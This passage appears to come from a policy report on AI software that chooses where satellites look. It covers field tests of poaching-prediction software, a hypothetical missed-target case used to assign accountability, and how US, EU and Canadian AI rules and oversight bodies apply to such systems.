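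This method uses a model to predict what the satellite would have seen had it looked elsewhere. If the model contains the false assumption that South is quiet, it will predict that a photograph of South would have shown nothing. The method is still useful for finding decisions that seem wrong even under the system's own assumptions. Raz and colleagues illustrate the idea but do not measure how often such predictions are right.

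### Sending rangers where the software expects little

The closest thing to a full field test of these ideas comes from wildlife protection. In *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019) tested PAWS, software that predicts where rangers are likely to find snares and other signs of poaching. They sent rangers to places with high, medium and low predicted risk in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia.

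An earlier test in another Ugandan park had sent rangers only to recommended areas and compared their finds with past averages, so other factors, such as a change in the number of rangers, could have explained any difference. A later eight-month test, which *AI for Social Impact* (2020) also describes, covered 27 areas with either high or low predicted risk. Xu and colleagues added the medium-risk group and tested the software in new parks.

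They chose areas that rangers had rarely patrolled, so that the software could not succeed just by repeating old patrol patterns. They did not tell the rangers which areas belonged to which group. In Cambodia, for example, the rangers received only the coordinates of 15 3-by-3-kilometre blocks, five from each group. The table shows how many 1-kilometre squares the rangers patrolled and in how many of those they found poaching activity.

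| Trial | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda, Nov–Dec 2017 | 6 of 18 (33%) | 5 of 21 (24%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Uganda, Jan–Mar 2018 | 17 of 36 (47%) | 7 of 34 (21%) | 1 of 13 (8%) |
| Cambodia, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 14 of 42 (33%) | 5 of 40 (13%) | 0 of 36 |
| Cambodia, Feb–Mar 2019 | 7 of 22 (32%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | None found |

The order is the same every time, and Xu and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant in both parks. Without the low-risk patrols, they could have reported only that about a third or more of the recommended squares had poaching activity, with no way to tell whether that was better than patrolling elsewhere.

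The Ugandan results are weaker than they look, though, because the rangers patrolled the high-risk squares more thoroughly. In the first trial they covered about 4 kilometres in each high-risk square and 1.3 in each low-risk one. They found one active square for every 6 kilometres of patrol in the low-risk squares, compared with one for every 12 in the high-risk squares. But measuring by kilometre is biased against the high-risk squares, since a square counts only once however far the rangers walk in it. In the second trial, the rates per kilometre were about equal in the high- and medium-risk squares, and much higher than in the low-risk ones.

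The first Cambodian trial is more convincing because patrol effort was much closer to equal across the risk groups. Rangers found one active square for every 7 kilometres patrolled in the high-risk group and one for every 22 in the medium-risk group, and found none in 84 kilometres of low-risk patrols.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the Cambodian rangers can "confidently spend less time" in low-risk areas. That is reasonable, but the evidence does not support stopping altogether. Finding nothing in 36 squares is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%, and the upper limit is probably higher because the squares came from only a few blocks. Rangers also miss well-hidden snares, and if they stopped going, nobody would notice when poachers moved in.

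The trials also cannot show what share of all the poaching in a park the software would find, because Xu and colleagues did not draw the areas at random from the whole park. In Cambodia they left out the better-patrolled half of the blocks and then applied the park manager's criteria, such as closeness to roads. The results are good evidence for the narrower claim that the software can rank rarely patrolled areas.

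*Generative AI Against Poaching* (2025) describes new trials, planned for Murchison Falls and Nigeria's Cross River National Park, that are meant to fix the problem of unequal effort. Rangers will again not know the risk groups, but they will patrol all three about equally, and researchers will count the snares found per kilometre.

A satellite operator could run such a trial more easily than a park can, because a satellite can photograph every site exactly once with the same camera. Thirty images per group would be enough to show whether the model's ranking is badly wrong. If the operator also chose the sites within each group at random and recorded each group's size, an auditor could weight the same 90 images by group size to estimate how much the model misses.

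## Which rules apply, and who answers for a missed target

People are accountable for a choice if someone else can make them explain it and can impose a correction. The correction might be a new software setting, a different contract or a new officer in the job. The organisation has to name the accountable person or body in advance, or an investigator will have nobody to ask.

The idea is easiest to apply to an act. After an air strike on the wrong building, there is usually an order that shows who gave it. A missed target may leave no such record, because the software ranked the place low, no satellite photographed it, and perhaps nobody noticed that a choice had been made.

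### The brickworks

Suppose a headquarters near a disputed border has 500 satellite looks a day, and its software scores 5,000 candidate sites. On Tuesday the model gives one of them, an abandoned brickworks, a 0.8% probability of hostile activity. The staff have given sites in that district an importance of 10, and a camera would detect such activity nine times in ten, so the expected value of a look is 0.008 × 10 × 0.9 = 0.072. The lowest-scoring site on the day's schedule has a value of 0.11, so no satellite photographs the brickworks. On Thursday a militia launches drones from the brickworks yard and kills four soldiers.

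The attack doesn't prove that anyone chose badly. If each of the 4,500 rejected sites had a 0.8% chance of being active, about 36 of them would be active on an average day, and the headquarters has no looks left for them. Investigators have to judge the choice by what people knew on Tuesday, which they can do only if the software recorded the candidates it rejected.

It is more useful for them to ask what each person controlled than what would have prevented the attack. The second question can't settle the matter, because several different changes would have put the brickworks on the schedule. A forecast of 1.5% would have done it, as would an importance of 20, or a rule that a satellite must visit every listed site once a week, if the brickworks was due that Tuesday.

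The model's builder answers for the forecast. Suppose random looks in the previous month had covered 200 sites that the model gave a 0.8% chance of activity, and found activity at seven. Only one or two would be expected at that rate, so the forecasts were probably too low. If the builder did nothing about this result, it would have to explain why, unless the headquarters never passed the result on. In that case, the headquarters would have to explain.

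MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 and makes developers fully accountable for the security, functionality and integrity of code that AI helped them write. This is narrower than accountability for forecasts, because the code can work exactly as the developers intended and still forecast 0.8% for a site where the true figure is 3.5%.

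Whoever set the weights answers for the importance of 10. That number is a judgement, so they have to give reasons for it, for example that the district had been quiet and that convoys elsewhere needed the cameras more. If the 10 was a default that nobody at the headquarters ever reviewed, no one may be able to give a reason.

The collection manager approved a list of 500 targets that did not include the brickworks. It would be unfair to make her answer for a site the screen never showed her. If she had the authority to get a map of recent coverage, she could still have to explain why she did not ask for one.

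An analyst may have had a villager's report of trucks at the brickworks and never requested an image. Or the analyst may have written on Wednesday that there was no sign of an attack in the district, without mentioning that no satellite had photographed the brickworks for 40 days. The second mistake is easier to judge, because the analyst knew, or could have checked, which places the satellites had covered.

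The commander answers for the arrangement as a whole, including the number of looks and the absence of any minimum coverage. This fits the Pentagon's general position, stated in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool lies with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". A commander therefore can't blame the program. But the Pentagon's statement is about lawful use, and failing to photograph a brickworks probably breaks no law.

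If the headquarters had instead bought a commercial report on the district, the supplier might have chosen which 20 places to photograph. A supplier is accountable mainly through its contract. If the contract called for a report and up to 20 new images, 20 images of the wrong places may satisfy it. The buyer can demand a fuller explanation if the contract also requires a list of the places the supplier considered and left out.

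A supplier can also reasonably object if the buyer used its model for the wrong job. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, a paper on AI that supports military decisions, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) warn that models tend to fail in settings unlike those in their training data. A model trained on busy ports may be useless for brickworks. The Pentagon has also moved to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The less say a vendor has over how the military uses its model, the harder it is to hold the vendor responsible for a bad use.

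The commander therefore seems the best person to answer ultimately for a missed target, because they have authority over everyone in the chain except the supplier and perhaps the builder. But the commander can explain Tuesday's choice only if the people who supplied the forecast and the weights wrote down their reasons.

### Rules for the intelligence agencies

The US rule that comes closest to covering tasking software is ICD 505, *Artificial Intelligence*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for all US intelligence agencies. It applies to machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people. Software that forecasts activity and points satellites fits that description, although the directive does not mention tasking.

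Each agency must name a chief AI officer, who oversees its AI from development to retirement. The chief AI officer for all the agencies can ask that official how the agency's AI is performing. The agency must also have a process for working out who is accountable for outputs that are "unexpected, inaccurate, or unintentionally biased". It must make its AI auditable, audit it periodically and keep testing for unexpected changes in performance.

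Several of these duties are hard to apply when the AI fails to flag a target. Users must know how to give feedback on the AI's performance, but nobody at the headquarters would give feedback on a score they had never seen. Staff must be able to challenge and reject the AI's recommendations, but the software made no recommendation about the brickworks. Staff also remain accountable for outcomes "derived from insights gleaned using AI", but the software produced no insight in this case.

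Another provision, which could be more useful, requires an agency to give at least 30 days' notice of an expected change to its AI that could significantly harm another agency's work. Suppose the NRO planned to have its AI give ships more weight, and a test run showed that NGA would lose half its images of one border. The notice would give NGA time to object before it lost the images, but only if the NRO had run the test and recognised the problem.

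Agencies must also follow the intelligence community's principles of AI ethics, which include lawfulness, transparency and accountability. These principles are general enough to cover tasking, but ICD 505 uses them as safeguards for privacy and civil liberties, and failing to photograph the brickworks did not invade anyone's privacy.

The analytic standards are more specific. ICD 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and explain their uncertainties, including gaps in what they know, and ICD 206 sets rules for citing sources. Under these standards, the analyst in the example should have told readers about the 40 days without a photograph if the gap mattered to the judgement. ICD 505 requires the agencies, where relevant, to design AI that lets staff meet both standards, which is a good argument for showing analysts which areas the satellites have not photographed.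 But the standards apply only when an analyst writes a report, so if nobody writes about the district, they don't require anyone to disclose the gap.

The NRO also has its own strategy, released in December 2025. Mesch reported at the time that the agency plans to adopt AI "rapidly and responsibly" across all its mission areas, presumably including tasking, to strengthen decisions and improve results. But the strategy sets out aims, and a commander who has lost soldiers could not use it to make anyone at the NRO explain a low score.

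### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

ICD 505 takes its minimum rules for managing risk from NSM-25, a national security memorandum that President Biden issued in October 2024, and from a framework published with it. On 5 June 2026 President Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

Because of that phrase, the rules that ICD 505 borrowed from the 2024 framework probably no longer apply. Most of the directive probably remains in force, because it also cites several laws and an executive order as authority. The new memorandum requires agencies to bring their policies into line with it, but it is unclear whether the intelligence director's office has revised ICD 505 since.

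Losing the limits in the 2024 framework, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, may make little difference for the brickworks. Those limits included a ban on distributing intelligence reports based solely on AI output without a clear warning to readers, and a requirement that trained people oversee AI estimates of civilian casualties before a strike. If no satellite photographed a site, there is no report to put a warning on.

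NSPM-11 requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. A scheduler that always picks the highest scores could meet that definition while skipping the brickworks every day. The controllability requirement is more likely to cover missed targets, because it means being able to monitor a system's "operation and outcomes" and correct them. An agency that took "outcomes" to include missed targets would need a way to estimate them, such as random looks.

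The memorandum also makes commanders and agency heads accountable, but for preventing censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and for protecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties. It creates no right enforceable in court, so a dead soldier's family could not use it to demand an explanation.

Observers disagree about whether the memorandum tightened or loosened control. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group, argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw it as part of a more cautious approach. Its effect on tasking depends largely on documents it ordered, including a governance policy for AI in national security systems, due in early September,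 and standard testing methods, due a month later. A classified annex was also due in September, so some of the most important rules may be secret.

### Where the weapons rules stop

The Pentagon's best-known rule on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It binds the whole Department of Defense, including agencies such as the NRO, but it governs weapons and exempts unarmed platforms. The exemption covers a satellite that carries only a camera, even if it selects its own targets.

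NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate* noted in early September that the deadline was near. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has published a new text. Before the deadline, analysts were arguing about how much the directive should cover.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, takes the broadest view. It argues that a weapon system now includes the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Under that definition, the weapons rules would cover software that photographs a launcher and passes its position straight to a missile battery, but not software that counts fishing boats. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favors tightening the existing definitions, because people already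 confuse different kinds of autonomous weapon.

Even the wider definition would not cover the brickworks, because the software ranked it too low to image, let alone strike. The definition would also be hard to apply to a shared satellite, whose images might go to both a missile battery and a flood-relief team on the same day.

For AI outside weapons, the Pentagon relies on less binding guidance. A 2021 memo sets out six "responsible AI" tenets, which include oversight, testing and real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a GAO review published on 14 October 2026. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets are "a memo" and not a department instruction.

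GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that process surveillance data. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to represent the rest. Still, unless someone monitors a tasking model while it is in use, nobody will notice when its forecasts for places like the brickworks are wrong.

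The office that helps teach the guidelines is also small. It had permission to hire 10 people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026.

### Europe and Canada

The European Union's AI Act would not help here, because it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a government or a company. If a company sold the same scheduler to an army and to a shipping insurer, the insurer's use could fall under the Act. But the strictest duties apply to listed high-risk uses, and choosing where to photograph ships does not clearly match any of them.

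In Canada, the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency could examine why a headquarters left a site unseen. A 2019 law lets it review any national security or intelligence activity of any federal department, including the armed forces. It can see almost all classified records, though not cabinet secrets, and can consider whether a department used its powers reasonably as well as lawfully. But it can only recommend changes, so a minister who disagrees can leave the software as it is.

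The table shows which kinds of decision each rule or body reaches.

| Rule or body | Decision to look | Analysis | Use of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD 505 | Probably, but tasking is not named | Yes | Not its subject |
| Analytic standards | No | Yes | No |
| NRO's AI strategy | As a general aim | Where the NRO does it | No |
| NSPM-11 | In general terms | In general terms | Yes, partly through the update to 3000.09 |
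| Pentagon's AI tenets | As guidance | As guidance | As guidance |
| Directive 3000.09 | No | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Not for purely military or security use | Same | Same |
| Canada's review agency | Yes, afterwards | Yes, afterwards | Only the intelligence behind it |

### Whether looking needs rules of its own

It is reasonable to regulate satellite imaging less strictly than strikes, because taking a photograph kills nobody and a satellite that misses a port on Monday may be able to photograph it on Tuesday. The Pentagon already takes a similar approach to drone defences. A September 2026 directive, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, exempts equipment that is not a weapon, such as a passive sensor, from extensive legal review. Commanders must also weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment.

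Delay matters for satellites too. In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Additional Questions for Dr. Roger Mason* (2026), Mason, the nominee to lead the NRO, wrote that collection and processing must happen "at machine speed". If a missile launcher moves every 20 minutes, then after an hour of paperwork the satellite would be looking at a place the launcher has left.

The case for special rules is that satellite observations determine what people know when they make later decisions, as the misread truck traffic in Iraq showed. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis*, Blanchard and Taddeo (2023) point out that each stage of intelligence work influences the stages before and after it. Their review leaves out collection, partly because they consider its ethics relatively well explored. But the familiar worry about collection is that the state will see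 too much, not that it will see too little, as in the brickworks case.

The choice of where to point a satellite can also contribute to a wrongful death. Suppose the software is scored only on finding launchers. It photographs one in a yard but doesn't take a second image to show whether families are sheltering next door, because that image wouldn't raise its score. The weapons rules require the commander to exercise judgement before striking, but the commander has to do so without the most important evidence.

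The need for speed is a strong argument against making a person approve every look, but a much weaker one against naming the person responsible for the weights, requiring minimum coverage or recording rejected candidates. These measures take staff time, storage and a few looks, but they needn't delay an urgent cue.

The counter-drone directive has another rule that could be adapted for satellites. An official who rejects a commander's request must include a signed explanation. Nobody could sign 4,500 explanations a day for a satellite scheduler, but a collection manager could sign one whenever the software rejected a site that a commander had requested by name. The commander would then have someone to question, though this would not help with sites that nobody had requested.

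A rule could also depend on the kind of forecast. Probasco and colleagues recommend extra scrutiny for military software that makes predictions, unless well-understood physical laws and directly relevant data support them. Physics largely determines where a cargo ship will be in an hour, but whether a militia will use a brickworks next week depends on human decisions.

### What secrecy leaves to overseers

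Outsiders can do little of this checking. Blanchard and Taddeo had to rely on public information because agencies keep most of their uses of AI secret. Some of that secrecy is justified, because smugglers could use a published list of rejected sites to decide where to go. The people who demand explanations therefore need access to classified records.

Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US agencies, have that access and report to both Congress and the head of their agency. An inspector general could compare the software's scores with the results of random looks, if both exist. The defense secretary can stop an audit by the Pentagon's inspector general to protect national security, but must then tell Congress why.

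Congress can also demand explanations, and can impose corrections through laws and budgets. By law, the heads of intelligence agencies must keep Congress's intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", which explicitly includes any significant intelligence failure. Mason promised senators that he would do so if confirmed, withholding only material that was privileged or related to decisions still under discussion. The attack from the brickworks might well count as a significant failure, but an agency can report a miss only if it discovers it.

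Congress has so far taken a closer interest in weapons. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* deals with notification of waivers under Directive 3000.09. ICD 505 also lets intelligence agencies waive minimum rules for managing AI risk, but they report those waivers to the chief AI officer for all the agencies, and ICD 505 does not require anyone to send them to Congress.

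In one question to Mason, senators described "orders of magnitude growth" in tipping and cueing between satellites, and noted that the NRO and NGA each have specialists building models to direct collection. They asked how he would make good use of these scarce staff, but not how many targets the models miss. When they asked how to judge the success of future collection, Mason named speed, persistence and resilience, none of which measures whether a system photographs the right places.

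A committee could ask for more useful information without learning any site's name. It could ask who approved each change to the weights this year, how many listed sites had gone 90 days without a look, and what share of active sites the system found, as estimated from the random looks. Publishing the answers would be riskier. A smuggler who reads that the satellites find half of all active sites can estimate the chance that his own will be found, so the committee might have to question the agency in private.
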